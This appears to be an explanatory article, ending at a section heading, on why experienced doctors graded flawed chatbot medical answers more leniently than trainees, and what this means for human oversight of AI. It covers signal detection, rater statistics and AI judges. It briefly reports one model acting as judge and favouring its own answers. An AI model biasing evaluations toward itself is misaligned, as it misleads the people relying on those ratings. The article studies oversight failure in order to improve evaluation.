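# Why domain experts may overrate flawed AI answers: specialist and trainee grading of chatbots, and what it means for human oversight

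## How specialists and trainees graded the same chatbot answers

In March 2025, a group of doctors in Hong Kong reported that experienced infectious disease specialists gave chatbot answers higher marks than trainees gave the same answers (Chiu, Sridhar and colleagues, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations*). The difference appeared with all four chatbots and on all four qualities graded. Some of the answers the specialists rated higher contained advice that the researchers considered harmful, including a treatment plan that did not account for a possible tuberculosis infection of the nervous system. The researchers concluded that the specialists were more prone than the trainees to overlook such errors.

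The conclusion is awkward because the usual safeguard against a chatbot's mistakes is an expert who reads the output. Chiu and colleagues write that none of the chatbots they tested should go into clinical use without human supervision. If the most experienced supervisors are also the ones who let errors through, that supervision protects patients less than it seems to. The researchers called this a paradox in an early version of the paper, and "oversight paradox" is a convenient name for both the finding and the worry behind it.

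### Why the errors read well, and why doctors do the grading

A large language model is a program that has processed a very large amount of text and predicts what text should come next. A chatbot is a large language model that people use through a conversation window. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains that the model builds its answer one word or word fragment at a time and, on its own, cannot check a statement against reality. Many current systems can also search the web or open documents, which removes some errors but introduces others, since a model can misread its sources.

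The errors come in good prose because models learn the patterns of language more easily than isolated facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that grammar and spelling follow regular patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well. A fact that occurs only once in that text, such as a private person's birthday, follows no pattern, and a model can't work it out from the rest of the text. In a simplified setting, they prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces such errors, but most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so they reward confident guesses. Readers therefore can't judge a medical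 answer's accuracy by how well it is written, since a sentence that names the wrong drug can read as smoothly as one that names the right drug.

A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam, but five hundred words of advice about a patient are much harder to mark, because several different plans may be acceptable and the worst fault may be an omission. Researchers therefore ask doctors to read and score the answers. They have also tried using a second language model as the judge, with mixed results. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports an experiment in which three AI models repeated the comparisons that human specialists had made. The AI judges generally picked the same winner as the specialists but ranked the remaining tools differently. On a measure of agreement where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, Gemini 3.1 Pro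 averaged 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.267 and GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, averaged −0.200. Given evidence like this, *AI Consilium* (2026) keeps physicians as the primary reference and recommends checking any AI judge against their ratings, one criterion at a time, an approach that depends heavily on those ratings being right.

### Forty consultations, four chatbots, six graders

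The cases came from Queen Mary Hospital, a teaching hospital in Hong Kong with about 1,700 beds. Four clinical microbiologists there answered requests for advice about inpatients between October and December 2023, and the researchers used forty of their first-visit notes. *Protocol for human evaluation of generative artificial intelligence chatbots in clinical consultations* (Chiu and Chung, 2025) describes how the researchers turned the notes into test cases by removing identifying details, spelling out local abbreviations and deleting the original doctors' impression and plan. The deletion kept the chatbots from copying an answer. It also kept the graders from seeing what the microbiologists had concluded and advised, although each case file still had a section on the patient's antimicrobials and other treatments.

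Each case went to GPT-4.0 from OpenAI, Gemini Pro from Google, Claude 2 from Anthropic, and a custom version of GPT-4.0 that could look up passages in four medical reference books. All four received the same instructions: list the patient's active problems and any life-threatening complications, predict the examination findings, list the possible diagnoses, propose tests with reasons, set out a management plan, and summarise. The 40 cases produced 160 answers, and the chatbots' average answer length ranged from 440 words (Claude 2) to 577 words (GPT-4.0).

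Newer models have long since replaced these 2023 chatbots, so their marks are evidence of almost nothing about what AI can do now. The study is still useful for its evidence about the graders, because researchers still evaluate chatbots in much the same way. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Infectious Disease Decision-Making* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues gave ten real cases to ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in October 2025. Three attending doctors, each with more than ten years of experience, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. Most of the marks were 4 or 5, although the answers included clinically meaningful errors in some high-risk cases. No trainee graded those answers, so nobody knows whether a less experienced panel would have been harsher.

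Chiu and colleagues used two panels of three graders each. The specialists had completed their training in the field and had an average of 19.3 years of clinical experience. The trainees were qualified doctors still in specialist training, with an average of 5.3 years. None of the six had used a chatbot in clinical work before. Each grader marked all 160 answers, for a total of 960 evaluations. Based on the average answer lengths, each had about 82,000 words of chatbot text to read.

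The graders did not know which chatbot had written which answer, and they saw the cases and answers in random order. Hiding the chatbot's identity keeps a doctor's opinion of a company from affecting the comparison between chatbots. It does not remove differences between graders, and it did not hide that a machine had written every answer.

For each answer the graders chose one of five ordered labels, a format known as a five-point or Likert scale, in four domains:

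| Domain | What the grader judged | Lowest mark (1) | Highest mark (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | Whether the answer fits the clinical data in the case | Unverified or non-factual | Fully verified facts |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether it covers what the instructions asked for | Limited coverage | Complete coverage |
| Coherence | Whether the analysis is logical and clinically useful | Wholly incoherent | Fully coherent |
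| Medical harmfulness | How likely the advice is to hurt the patient | Severely harmful | Harmless |

A higher mark is better on all four scales, including harmfulness. The composite score, between 1 and 5, is the average of the four domain marks. Chiu and Chung acknowledge that nobody had validated the scale. They do report a high Cronbach's alpha (0.881), a statistic that increases when the four domain marks rise and fall together. This supports averaging the marks, but it does not show whether two graders agree or whether either of them is right.

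### Who graded mattered more than which chatbot wrote the answer

The study's main purpose was to compare the chatbots, and it found a clear but small difference. GPT-4.0 scored highest and Gemini Pro lowest, 0.231 points apart on the composite score. The custom version with the reference books did no better than plain GPT-4.0, perhaps because it seldom referred to them directly. The gap between the two groups of graders was far bigger on every chatbot. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published figures. Because the groups were of equal size, each group's average lies half the gap above or below the overall average.

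| Chatbot | Average composite score, all graders | Specialists' average minus trainees' | Specialists' average | Trainees' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.0 | 4.121 | 0.604 | 4.42 | 3.82 |
| Custom GPT-4.0 | 4.060 | 0.742 | 4.43 | 3.69 |
| Claude 2 | 3.919 | 0.867 | 4.35 | 3.49 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.890 | 0.796 | 4.29 | 3.49 |

The smallest gap between specialists' and trainees' scores is more than two and a half times the largest gap between chatbots. Specialists gave Gemini Pro, the weakest chatbot overall, a score of 4.29, while trainees gave GPT-4.0, the strongest, 3.82. Someone comparing a specialist-graded evaluation of one product with a trainee-graded evaluation of another could easily pick the worse one.

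The specialists also rated the chatbots more alike, with four averages within about 0.14 of a point of each other, compared with about 0.33 for the trainees. The specialists could have graded all the chatbots so generously that the top of the scale left little room for differences, or they could have missed faults that the trainees noticed. The averages alone can't show which explanation is right, and three graders per group is too few to give strong support to either.

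### The published percentages are easy to misread

Besides the averages, Chiu and colleagues report how often each group gave the top mark. For "fully verified facts", the figures are 23.96% for specialists and 2.71% for trainees. For "harmless", they are 27.71% and 5.63%. Specialists actually called more than half of the answers harmless, though the 27.71% figure would naturally be read as about a quarter.

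The two group figures for "fully verified facts" must be shares of all 960 evaluations. Each chatbot received 240 evaluations (forty answers, six graders). GPT-4.0 earned "fully verified facts" in 75 of its 240 (31.25%), the custom version in 66, Claude 2 in 59 and Gemini Pro in 56. That makes 256 out of 960, or 26.67%, which is exactly the sum of the two group figures. If they were shares of each group's own evaluations, the overall rate would be their average, about 13%, which is lower than the rate for any single chatbot. The same check works for "harmless", where the chatbots' totals of 88, 87, 71 and 74 add up to 320, a third of the 960.

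Each group made only 480 of the evaluations, so the rate within each group is twice the published figure:

| Top mark | Group | Published share (of all 960) | Number of marks | Share of the group's own 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verified facts | Specialists | 23.96% | 230 | 47.9% |
| Fully verified facts | Trainees | 2.71% | 26 | 5.4% |
| Harmless | Specialists | 27.71% | 266 | 55.4% |
| Harmless | Trainees | 5.63% | 54 | 11.3% |

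The correction doubles both figures in each comparison, so the ratios stay the same. Specialists were still about nine times as likely as trainees to rate an answer "fully verified facts" and about five times as likely to rate one "harmless". With the corrected figures, specialists rated most of the answers they read "harmless", compared with about one in nine for trainees.

The study's claim that fewer than two-fifths of the answers were harmless is based on a pooled figure of 33% of all evaluations. That figure is midway between the specialists' 55% and the trainees' 11% only because the study happened to recruit equal numbers of each. With four such specialists and two such trainees, the rate would have been about 41%, which is more than two-fifths. The 33% is also a share of evaluations, not of answers, and one grader could mark an answer harmless while another marked it moderately harmful.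 The claim that over 60% of answers carried some degree of harm has the same weakness. Specialists found some harm in 45% of cases and trainees in 89%, and both figures include the label "minimally harmful".

None of the four peer reviewers mentioned the group percentages in the comments the journal published. One said that a grader's training background would affect the marks, and asked about the graders' earlier experience with chatbots.

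### Five answers the researchers singled out

A gap in marks does not show which group was nearer the truth. For that, Chiu and colleagues turn to five answers, which they print with each group's average mark for harm and a comment on what was wrong:

| Case | What the chatbot advised | The researchers' objection | Specialists | Trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: brain abscess and a seizure after removal of a brain tumour | Claude 2: intravenous acyclovir, in case of herpes encephalitis | The treatment does not fit the clinical context | 3.7 | 2.3 |
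| 11: contact with tuberculosis, abnormal spinal fluid | Custom GPT-4.0: three antibiotics of the same family | It did not consider tuberculosis of the nervous system | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 30: infected collection in a thigh muscle, connected to a pressure sore, in a patient with an implanted heart pump | Custom GPT-4.0: regular wound care | It did not recommend surgery to clear the infected tissue | 4.7 | 3.0 |
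| 34: tendon-sheath infection of the hand with methicillin-sensitive *Staphylococcus aureus* | Claude 2: vancomycin and rifampicin | The drugs are wrong for this organism | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 37: sudden liver failure of unknown cause | Gemini Pro: two antiviral drugs | It misread the blood tests for hepatitis B and cytomegalovirus | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Case 11 is the most worrying. The patient had been exposed to tuberculosis, and the spinal fluid showed raised lymphocytes and monocytes, high protein and low glucose. Together, these ought to make a doctor think of tuberculous meningitis, which can kill quickly if treatment is late. The chatbot proposed combining piperacillin-tazobactam, meropenem and ceftriaxone, which overlap heavily and are not standard treatments for tuberculosis. The answer is clearly flawed because it contradicts the evidence in the case and leaves out the most important treatment,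 the one for tuberculosis.

With only three graders in a group, the individual marks can be worked out from the average. Three whole numbers no higher than 5 can average 4.7 only as 5, 5 and 4, so two specialists called this answer harmless and the third called it minimally harmful. The trainees did better, but not as well as the comment printed beside the case suggests. In it, Chiu and colleagues fault the specialists for failing to recognise a "severely harmful" response. Yet they report only four "severely harmful" marks in the entire study, three for Gemini Pro and one for Claude 2, so no trainee gave this answer that mark either. Without any 1s, the trainees' average of 2.3 must come from one 3 ("mildly harmful") and two 2s ("moderately harmful").

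The specialists gave Case 30 the same scores of 5, 5 and 4, and the fault there is also mostly a missing step. Wound care is reasonable advice for a pressure sore, but it is not enough when the sore leads to a pocket of infection inside a muscle, which usually needs draining or cutting out.

In the other three cases the specialists clearly took marks off. Case 34 is the clearest example. The laboratory had identified the organism and shown that ordinary anti-staphylococcal penicillins would work, so vancomycin, which doctors mostly keep for resistant strains, was a poor choice. Both groups said so, and the difference between their scores, 3.0 and 2.7, amounts to one point from one grader. In case 37 the chatbot treated past infections, shown by blood tests, as current ones. Both groups considered the advice harmful but disagreed about how harmful it was. Case 3 is more open to argument, because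 doctors often start acyclovir as a precaution while they wait for tests, and whether an unneeded antiviral deserves a 2 or a 4 depends partly on the grader's temperament.

Only two of the 160 answers provide direct evidence that specialists passed over serious errors. In both, the main fault was something the chatbot had left out, whereas the specialists did react when it recommended a plainly wrong drug. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an organiser of expert review might well want to test whether specialists are more likely to miss omissions than wrong recommendations.

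### How much weight the examples can bear

The researchers chose the five answers after the marking was over, because the groups had disagreed on them. Choosing this way will find cases where the specialists look careless, but would miss cases where the trainees marked down a good answer. There may have been a fair number of those, since the trainees called only 5% of the answers fully verified. A group that gives low marks to most answers would also look alert whenever an answer turned out to be flawed.

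No outside panel had decided beforehand how each patient should be managed, so the study had no independent reference standard for checking the chatbots' answers or the graders' marks. A peer reviewer also pointed out that the researchers had not compared the chatbots' answers with the real clinical decisions, although the hospital's notes contained them. The medical reasons for thinking the specialists were wrong in case 11 are persuasive, but for the other 155 answers we cannot tell how often the higher mark was the mistaken one.

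All six graders are among the paper's eleven authors, so the team that judged which marks were mistaken included the people who gave them. However, the three specialists put their names to a paper that criticises their own marking, which they would probably not have done if they thought the criticism was baseless.

Chiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why the specialists gave higher marks. They describe their own graders' orientation as brief and suggest that future studies calibrate graders better, with longer training and repeat sessions.

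Chiu, Sridhar and colleagues seem to have changed their view of the finding before publication. In August 2024 they posted a preprint, a version made public before peer review, with the same title and data. Its abstract describes the specialists as "erroneously assigning higher scores" and refers to an "unsettling paradox" in the human oversight of advanced AI. Its discussion calls the graders' oversights shortcomings and raises the possibility of cognitive bias. The 2025 article omits both quoted phrases. Its discussion instead says that the variation between groups is "not viewed as a shortcoming" and reflects the differences in clinical judgement found in everyday practice.

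However, the older view remains in the article. Its abstract still refers to disconcerting human vulnerabilities that were most apparent among experienced specialists, and its conclusion still describes the specialists as "paradoxically more susceptible" to overlooking inaccuracies. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the gap is ordinary variation in judgement, which would make the 4.7 for the tuberculosis case (case 11) one legitimate opinion among several. It is much more believable that the specialists overlooked the missing diagnosis in that case. The 4.7 would then be a mistake, and a patient treated on the strength of it could have died. The study provides no way to tell which explanation accounts for the general gap of 0.6 to 0.9 of a point across all 160 answers.

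## Telling a lenient grader from one who misses errors

The gap between specialists and trainees in Hong Kong has at least four possible explanations, with very different implications for patients. The specialists may have been lenient, seeing the same faults as the trainees but taking off fewer marks. They may have missed the faults. They may have understood the labels on the scale differently. Or they may have known that an answer which looked odd to a trainee was acceptable practice, in which case the higher mark was right.

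The wording of the scale allows for the last two. Chiu and Chung define medical harmfulness by how likely an answer is to hurt a patient, but their labels, from "harmless" to "severely harmful", describe how bad the harm would be. A grader who meets advice that would rarely cause harm, but could kill when it did, has to choose between the definition and the labels. An experienced doctor might also assume that the ward team would notice an obvious omission, and so rate the harm as unlikely. Graders had to check an answer against the case to award "fully verified facts", but a long management plan also contains much general medical knowledge, and a specialist can vouch for more of that than a trainee can. Some of the ninefold difference in top marks could come from this, even if every grader was careful.

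An average mark combines the effects of all four explanations. To separate them, an organiser first has to establish which answers are flawed, and then needs two numbers for each grader rather than a single average.

### Hits, false alarms and where a grader draws the line

Psychologists have a standard method for this, signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how ready they are to report it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study people who check AI output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats such monitoring as a detection task and lists reasons a person may miss a warning sign, including a badly designed screen, too little time and gaps in training.

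In the simplest version, a grader either flags an answer as flawed or approves it. The hit rate is the share of flawed answers that the grader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the grader flags.

The theory assumes that every answer arouses some suspicion in the grader. Flawed answers arouse more on average, but some sound answers look strange and some flawed ones look fine. The grader flags any answer that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people can move their criterion according to the consequences they face for each kind of mistake. A doctor who expects blame for a missed error will flag at the slightest doubt, while one who has to justify every objection in writing may let small doubts go.

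Sensitivity to errors, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed answers and for sound ones, measured in standard deviations. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, an experiment on perception, gives the usual formulas for d' and for the criterion, c:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

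The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that the grader flags flawed and sound answers at the same rate. A positive c means that the grader is reluctant to flag answers, which here means leniency. Unlike d', "sensitivity" in medicine usually refers to the hit rate alone. A grader can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything, but d' also accounts for the resulting false alarms.

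An average grade can reveal little about the person grading, as three hypothetical graders show. Each reads the same 100 answers, 40 flawed and 60 sound.

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged (of 40) | 20 | 36 | 12 |
| Sound answers flagged (of 60) | 5 | 28 | 13 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 8% | 47% | 22% |
| Sensitivity to errors (d') | 1.38 | 1.37 | 0.26 |
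| Criterion (c) | 0.69 | −0.60 | 0.65 |
| Answers approved | 75 | 36 | 75 |
| Flawed answers among those approved | 20 (27%) | 4 (11%) | 28 (37%) |

For grader A, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.083) is −1.38, which makes d' 1.38. Grader B has almost the same d' but flags answers far more readily. Grader C approves exactly as many answers as A but can barely tell flawed answers from sound ones. If all three gave a 5 to every answer they approved and a 2 to every answer they flagged, A and C would both average 4.25 and B would average 3.08. Judged by these averages, A and C look interchangeable and B looks like the problem. Yet C's approval barely lowers the chance that an answer is flawed, from 40% across all answers to 37% among those C approves.

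A's leniency is a problem too, since A approves 20 flawed answers and B only four, but it is much easier to fix than C's problem. Telling A to flag answers over smaller doubts would raise A's hit rate towards B's, though it would also produce more false alarms. The same instruction would make C object to sound answers almost as often as to flawed ones. C needs more knowledge, more time or a better way of checking.

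A grader who flags no sound answers has a false alarm rate of 0, for which z is minus infinity, so the rate needs correcting before d' can be calculated. The usual correction adds half an answer to the number flagged and one to the total, so that 0 out of 60 becomes 0.5 out of 61. With 40 flawed and 60 sound answers, each d' in the table has a standard error of about 0.3, which is small enough to tell A from C but not to rank two graders who are half a point apart. With only ten flawed answers among the hundred, the standard error for grader A would be about 0.44.

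Marks from 1 to 5 also have to be converted into flags, for instance by counting every mark of 3 or below as a flag. The cut-off affects the hit and false alarm rates, so it is better to calculate them at every possible cut-off. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate then gives a curve for each grader, and a grader with a higher curve is better at separating flawed answers from sound ones, however generous the marks.

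Radiologists have evaluated themselves in this way for years, because a biopsy or later follow-up shows who had cancer. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave 28 readers of differing experience the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with confirmed breast cancer. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reported a hit rate of 53% for trainees and 72% for radiologists with up to ten years of experience, with no significant difference in how often the two groups cleared normal images. This suggests that the trainees in that study were worse at telling suspicious images from normal ones, not just more reluctant to flag them. The Hong Kong study can't support a similar conclusion in either direction.

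### The Hong Kong marks fit good specialists and bad ones

The five answers that Chiu and colleagues singled out are all flawed, so grading them can produce hits and misses but no false alarms, and d' can't be calculated without a false-alarm rate. The marks for all 160 answers include false alarms, but nobody can identify them without a reference standard.

A rough calculation shows that the published percentages are compatible with very different levels of skill among the specialists. If every mark below "harmless" counts as a flag, the specialists flagged about 45% of the time and the trainees 89%. If exactly half of the answers were harmful to some degree, the trainees must have flagged more than three-quarters of the harmless answers, even if they caught every harmful one. The specialists might have flagged 89% of the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones, which would make them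 superb graders, or 45% of each, in which case their marks carried no information about harm.

The narrow spread of the specialists' averages looks at first like better evidence, since a grader who misses faults will see less difference between a good chatbot and a poor one. But it helps to look at how many marks each group took off, which is the distance between its average and a perfect 5:

| Chatbot | Taken off by specialists | Taken off by trainees |
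|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.0 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| Custom GPT-4.0 | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Claude 2 | 0.65 | 1.51 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 | 1.51 |

The specialists took off a little less than half as many marks as the trainees from every chatbot. Both groups ranked the two versions of GPT-4.0 above the other two chatbots, and the proportional gap between best and worst was similar. The specialists' lowest-rated chatbot lost 25% more marks than their highest-rated one, compared with 28% more for the trainees. The narrow spread in the specialists' scores is therefore about what their higher averages would predict, and adds little further evidence. Graders would produce these figures if they saw every fault but took off half as much for each, or if they penalised faults in full but noticed only half of them.

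A ceiling effect probably contributed, since the specialists gave so many 5s, the highest mark. A ceiling effect can hide differences among good answers, but it can't explain a high mark for a bad answer, because graders could still give a 2.

General leniency also doesn't account very well for case 11, the patient with possible tuberculosis of the nervous system. Averaged over the four chatbots, the specialists' composite scores were about 0.75 of a point above the trainees'. The gap on harm was 2.3 points in case 11, but only 0.3 for the wrong antibiotics for the hand infection in case 34, so the specialists were rather severe about that answer by their own generous standards. The researchers chose these cases for their disagreements, and some large gaps would turn up by chance in any set of 160. Still, general leniency should have raised the specialists' scores for both answers by a similar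 amount.

### Why p < 0.001 says little about other specialists

Chiu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between the two groups on every chatbot. This means a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if there were no real difference. However, the test does not support the conclusion that specialists in general mark more generously than trainees.

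The researchers used a paired t-test, which compares the specialists' and trainees' marks for each answer and measures how consistent the difference is across answers. The test treats the answers as a sample but the six doctors as fixed, so a tiny p-value means that these three specialists would very probably give higher marks than these three trainees again if all six graded another batch of similar answers. Whether three other specialists would do the same depends on how much doctors of equal seniority differ from one another, and grading more answers would not make up for having so few doctors.

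With three specialists and three trainees, a two-sided permutation test on the doctors' average marks cannot give a p-value below 0.10, whatever the size of the gap or the number of answers. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six carry the label "specialist", and if seniority had no effect on marking, each would be equally likely. In the most extreme result, all three specialists have higher averages than all three trainees, which happens in one labelling out of 20. A two-sided test also counts the reverse, with all the trainees on top, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20. A t-test on the six averages could give a smaller p-value, but only by assuming that leniency follows a bell curve among doctors, and six people are too few to check that.

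Slightly larger panels can produce much smaller p-values. With four graders in each group, there are 70 possible splits and the smallest p-value is 0.029. With five in each, there are 252 splits and the smallest p-value is 0.008. An organiser who wants to compare two kinds of grader needs at least four of each, and four is enough only if the two groups' scores don't overlap.

We can't tell whether the Hong Kong groups were so cleanly separated, because the article gives averages by group and not by doctor. The specialists called answers harmless 266 times, and one unusually lenient specialist can't fully explain that total. Even if one had called all 160 answers harmless, the other two would still have done so for a third of theirs on average, three times the trainees' average rate. But the trainees' 54 "harmless" marks could all have come from a single trainee, who would then have used the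 label about as often as those other two specialists. According to the article, its data are in a public repository, so it should be possible to check this.

Chiu and Chung listed the small number of graders among the limitations of their protocol. In the peer reviews published with the article by Chiu and colleagues, one of the four reviewers objected that forty cases might be too few to support general conclusions. None of the reviewers asked for more graders, which would have helped more than adding cases.

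In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audit their own benchmark and show how much this can matter. Eight language models summed up the emotion of Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers scored every result for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 scores. The differences between the models had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ when the researchers treated the three raters as fixed, but 0.76 when they treated them as a sample of possible raters. The raters disagreed about which models were better by more than the models differed on average, and removing one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters with the current number of sentences, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

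The three raters in the emoji study gave average marks of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Nobody had divided them into experts and beginners, yet the highest and lowest averages were 1.5 points apart, twice the average gap in Hong Kong. Choosing emojis is more a matter of taste than choosing antibiotics, so doctors may well differ less. But if they differ even half as much, it would not be surprising for three lenient graders to end up in the same group by chance.

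### What examiners show about strictness and experience

Medical examiners have long called strict colleagues hawks and lenient ones doves. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) measured this difference in the practical examination that doctors in the UK take to join the Royal Colleges of Physicians. At each station two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark independently, so any consistent difference between their marks must come from the examiners. The data covered 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks.

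They estimated that 87% of the systematic variation in marks came from the candidates, 12% from the strictness of the examiners and 1% from the difficulty of the stations. By contrast, *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 analysis of a communication skills test in which examiners' strictness accounted for 44% of the variation and students' ability for only about 10%.

The British result on experience was the opposite of Hong Kong's. Examiners who had assessed more candidates were slightly stricter, but the correlation was only 0.082, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in strictness. Age made no detectable difference. McManus and colleagues could not tell whether examining makes people stricter or whether strict people volunteer to examine more often. Their study also included only examiners, most of them well into their careers, so it doesn't show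 how strictly doctors still in training grade. Still, it makes it less plausible that years of practice generally make doctors more lenient.

Examiners' strictness was fairly stable over time. Among those who had seen at least 200 candidates, estimates from two separate periods correlated at 0.6. Yet correcting for strictness would have changed the result for only about 4% of candidates. The follow-up study *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* attributes this partly to the fact that ten different examiners assess each candidate, which limits the effect of any one strict or lenient examiner. In a chatbot evaluation with three graders, each grader has a much larger effect on the result.

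### Correcting for leniency

The first of two common ways to account for leniency is a mixed model, a form of regression that gives each grader a personal starting point. *Who and What?* (2026), which analyses how people label offensive language, explains that one person may be more sensitive to hateful text than another, and that a "random intercept" for each person captures this. Each answer can have its own intercept too, since some answers are better than others. A mixed model of the Hong Kong data would compare the gap between specialists and trainees with the differences among doctors of the same rank. It would give a realistic margin of error, which would probably be wide with only six graders.

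Some clinical evaluations already work this way. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), on advice for people with diabetes who wear glucose monitors, used random intercepts for both the case and the rater. The rater intercept adjusts for raters who are generous to everybody, but not for raters who disagree about whether the machine or the clinician wrote the better advice, which was the main problem in the emoji study. The model also needs a "random slope" to account for that disagreement, which lets the difference between the two sources vary from rater to rater.

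Accounting for each rater's behaviour makes evaluations more expensive. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rose when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items. For DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters under one measure increased from 40 to 100.

The second method is many-facet Rasch measurement, which McManus and colleagues used for their examiners. Other researchers have since brought it to AI. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it to show that language models differ systematically from human raters in severity and in how they use the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives the equation for five-point marks:

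log [P(mark is c + 1) / P(mark is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a grader gives the higher of two neighbouring marks. Those odds rise with the quality of the text (θ) and fall with the severity of the grader (ρ), the difficulty of scoring well in that domain (δ) and the difficulty of the particular step on the scale (τ), since moving from 4 to 5 may be harder than moving from 2 to 3. A computer estimates all of these together and can then calculate the mark an answer would have received from a grader of average severity.

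The equation also shows how a ceiling on scores can make a grader who notices differences in quality look like one who misses them. A strict grader might be choosing between a 4 and a 5 for each of two answers that differ in quality by one unit. If the poorer answer has a 38% chance of getting the 5, the better one has a 62% chance. For a grader two units more lenient, the chances are 82% and 92%. Both graders respond equally to quality, but the gap is 24 percentage points for the strict grader and only about ten for the lenient one.

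Rasch adjustment is most useful when graders mark different answers, since one of them may have drawn a harder batch. It then requires some overlap between the batches. If doctors A and B share some answers, and B and C share others, the method can compare all three, but it can't compare two hospitals that never mark any of the same answers. McManus and colleagues found that pooling two sittings of the examination was not always enough to connect all the examiners. In Hong Kong everyone graded everything, so the raw averages already show who was more generous.

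McManus and colleagues advise against telling examiners whether they are hawks (strict) or doves (lenient) so that they can correct themselves. A stable bias is easy to subtract afterwards, but it becomes hard to subtract if it shifts as the examiner tries to compensate. They suggest pairing a hawk with a dove instead. Chiu and colleagues call for longer training and repeated calibration, which seems to conflict with this advice. But training can settle what "mildly harmful" means, which subtraction can't. It is therefore sensible to train graders before the marking starts and then leave their standards alone.

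Adjusting marks for severity can't correct for a grader's failure to notice errors. If grader C in the imaginary example had marked too kindly, the computer could lower all of C's marks by the same amount, but they still wouldn't distinguish flawed answers from sound ones. The adjustment also uses the average grader as its standard, so it can't reveal an error that nearly everyone missed. The model can, however, identify individual marks that don't fit a grader's usual severity. The specialists' marks in case 11 might well stand out, and an organiser could then ask another doctor to review the answer.

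### What agreement between graders proves

Many evaluations report how well the graders agreed, but some of the statistics for this are poor. Ordinary correlation is the worst choice because it ignores differences in leniency. If one doctor gives four answers 5, 4, 5 and 4 and another gives them 3, 2, 3 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the doctors never gave the same mark.

Two better measures are the intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between the answers. Its "absolute agreement" version counts a constant difference in leniency as disagreement, so it is the one to use when the marks themselves matter. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between graders with the disagreement expected if marks were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement,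 and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Sadab and Sakhawat first took correlations of about 0.17 between their raters as a sign of low but positive agreement, but alpha for the same marks was 0.014, which is close to chance.

Both measures come in several forms, and a figure is hard to interpret unless the report names the form. In *ChiEngMixBench* (2026), a test of how models mix Chinese and English terms, three people's marks for 100 texts gave an alpha of 0.92 when the researchers treated the steps between marks as equal, and 0.77 when they used only the order of the marks. The intraclass correlation in the emoji study was 0.116 for a single grader and 0.282 for the average of all three. Chiu and colleagues report neither measure for their six doctors.

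A low alpha does not always mean that graders disagree much. If two doctors each give a 4 to five answers out of 100 and a 5 to the rest, but choose different answers for the 4s, they give the same mark to 90 of the 100. Alpha is still slightly below zero, because two doctors who each gave five 4s at random would agree about as often. This can easily happen with generous panels, so the full distribution of marks is worth publishing alongside alpha.

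High agreement is easier to misread because graders who trained in the same field can miss the same errors. The three specialists agreed almost completely on case 11, but all three had approved a plan with no treatment for tuberculosis.

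## Why a knowledgeable reader passes over an error

The three Hong Kong specialists who approved a plan without tuberculosis treatment in case 11 almost certainly had the knowledge to reject it but did not use it. Psychologists have found several ways in which people miss errors they know enough to catch. Most of these affect beginners as well as experts, though, and a cause that affects both equally can't explain why the Hong Kong specialists gave higher marks than the trainees. Explaining this difference requires a cause that gets stronger with experience or affects only experienced doctors.

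### Reading for the gist

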